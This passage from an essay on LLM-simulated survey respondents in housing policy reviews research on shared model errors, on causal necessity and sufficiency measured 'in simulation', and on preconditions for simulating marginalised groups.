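When researchers have no real answers to compare with, an obvious precaution is to run several language models and see whether they agree. Zerhoudi tested how well this works in *Wrong Together* (2026). Six models from four families answered 60 questions from international opinion surveys, each time playing a random person from one of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their average with the real survey results and counted an estimate as invalid if it was more than 10 percentage points off, after allowing for sampling error.

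Disagreement between the models was a fairly good sign that an estimated difference between countries was invalid. Given one invalid and one valid estimate of a difference, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For estimates of a single country's answers, the figure was only 71%.

This is because the models share many of their errors. In this invented example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B would apply for a flat, so the true gap is 10 points.

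| Type of error | Simulated A | Simulated B | Simulated gap | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models overstate both groups by 15 | 65% | 55% | 10 | No |
| All models overstate A by 15 and B by 5 | 65% | 45% | 20 | No |
| Each model makes its own error | 45–65% | 35–55% | −10 to 30 | Yes |

The first type of error makes the estimate for each group inaccurate but cancels out in the gap between groups. The third type produces a warning. The second type neither cancels out nor produces a warning, and a stereotype shared by all the models would be an error of this type.

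In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variation in errors was common to all six models. About two-thirds of that was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when countries were compared. The rest, 21% of the original variation, was shared by the models but differed between countries. This part can't be detected from disagreement among the models or removed by comparing groups.

Even with the good warnings, many bad estimates remained. Of 14,388 differences between countries, 20% were valid, 32% invalid and 48% too uncertain to classify. With each question weighted equally, 63.7% of the classifiable differences were invalid. Sending the fifth with the most disagreement to human researchers would have lowered this to 54.8%. Two of the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

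Real answers from some groups can help correct the simulated answers of others. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut their average error from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. A housing office could similarly survey a few groups of tenants and correct its simulation of the rest, but this would fix only the errors that the groups share.

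The study covers single answers to opinion questions, and its groups are countries rather than, say, income groups within a city. A policy audit also has to estimate how much a gap changes under a new rule, which is harder. An error that always inflates one group's results by the same amount would cancel out of that estimate too. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realistic answers did not guarantee accurate estimates of an intervention's effects, and that errors in those estimates depended more on the country than errors in the answers did.

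### Causes that hold "in simulation"

Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose stricter language for what such simulations find. They write about online communities, but the proposal applies equally to housing. Let *X* = 1 mean that a possible cause is present and *Y* = 1 that the outcome occurs. *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the outcomes the same case would have without and with the cause. They separate two meanings of "*X* causes *Y*":

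- **Necessity:** the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, in cases where both occurred, or P(*Y*₀ = 0 | *Y* = 1, *X* = 1).
- **Sufficiency:** the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, in cases where neither occurred, or P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *Y* = 0, *X* = 0).

Nobody can observe the same household under two policies, but a simulator can run both. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs with the outcome when the cause is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. Then

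necessity = 1 − *p*₀ ÷ *p*₁

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)

In one example, 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment without a program that answers rude messages, and 8% do with it. The necessity of the program's absence for harassment is 0.73, so most of the discussions that turned into severe harassment without the program would have stayed civil with it. The sufficiency of its absence is only 0.24, because most of the discussions that stayed civil with the program would also have stayed civil without it.

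The formulas require the experimenter to assign the cause independently of everything else, which is easy in a simulator. They also require that the cause never push any case in the opposite direction. An allocation policy usually breaks the second condition, because giving a home to one household denies it to another. Suppose 23 of 51 households miss out under first come, first served, and 23 also miss out when the poorest ten get priority. Both formulas then give zero, although switching policies may have changed the outcome for several households. Goyal and colleagues note that in such cases the formulas give only a lower bound.

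It is better to calculate the figures for each group. If six of the poorest ten households miss out on a home under first come, first served and three do under priority, the necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Half of the poor households that missed out under first come, first served would have got a home under priority, provided that priority harms none of the ten.

Goyal and colleagues call such figures "simulator-conditional" and say every claim should include the words "in simulation". They consider a simulator adequate if its *p*₀ and *p*₁ are close to the real values. A city that knew both real values would have little need for the simulator, so they suggest first testing it on interventions whose effects are already known, to see whether it at least ranks them correctly.

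The label is accurate, but it may not change many decisions. The US lung committee knew its figures came from a simulation and still relied on them when it decided against giving type O patients extra points.

### Should anyone simulate marginalised groups?

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that language models tend to stereotype groups, and that a simulation makes the stereotype look like a technical finding. Once the finding is in an official record, later models may use it as a baseline. They argue that better data would not solve this, because the historical records that could be used to check a simulation are themselves products of discriminatory policy. Accurate simulations can also be dangerous, since a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government plan deportations as well as design services for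 them.

They propose three preconditions:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** Such a simulation should have no significant role in a decision unless its makers calibrated it with the community's participation, checked it against what members report about their lives, and disclosed which differences within the group it can't capture. Otherwise they should leave the group out and say so prominently.
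2. **Do not simulate people without their participation.** The people concerned should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the interpretation afterwards.
3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning body should do the validation, and people affected should have a formal way to object.

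The lung case supports their caution, because the committee might have given type O patients more points from the start if the forecast for them had not been falsely reassuring.

Leaving a group out of a simulation also causes problems. Officials still have to guess how poor tenants will respond to a new rule, and they may never write those guesses down or test them. An audit that omits the disadvantaged group can't find a gap between groups. The argument about historical records is also too sweeping. Old application records may well reflect discrimination, but a city can count who gets a home after a rule changes, and it can ask tenants beforehand, as the Dutch survey did.

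Simulation is easiest to justify when a real trial is impossible but people can check what the simulation suggests. For example, nobody can stage a real panic to test an evacuation plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a stadium simulation with up to 13,000 agents, including students with accessibility needs. If those students get stuck at a simulated exit, the organisers can inspect the real one. Similarly, Max's misleading advice could prompt a housing office to ask tenants where they get their information. As with the what-if analysis in FairSense, a simulator can raise a useful question without being accurate, but the office would need an accurate one to conclude that a policy will harm nobody. No language-model simulation described here has been shown to be accurate enough for that.

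The first precondition allows such exploratory use, because it applies only to simulations with a significant role in a decision. The second has no such exception, so it would rule out even a quick run to find questions worth asking tenants. That seems too strict, although tenants should be involved before the results influence a policy.

The third precondition matters more because these simulations are cheap to run. Ji and colleagues estimate that a run with 50 agents takes 25 minutes and costs $3. A housing office could try hundreds of prompts, models and memory settings and publish only the run that favours its preferred policy. Luo and colleagues want developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation and how others have used it. If those reports also listed every run, outsiders could see whether the office had published only a favourable one.
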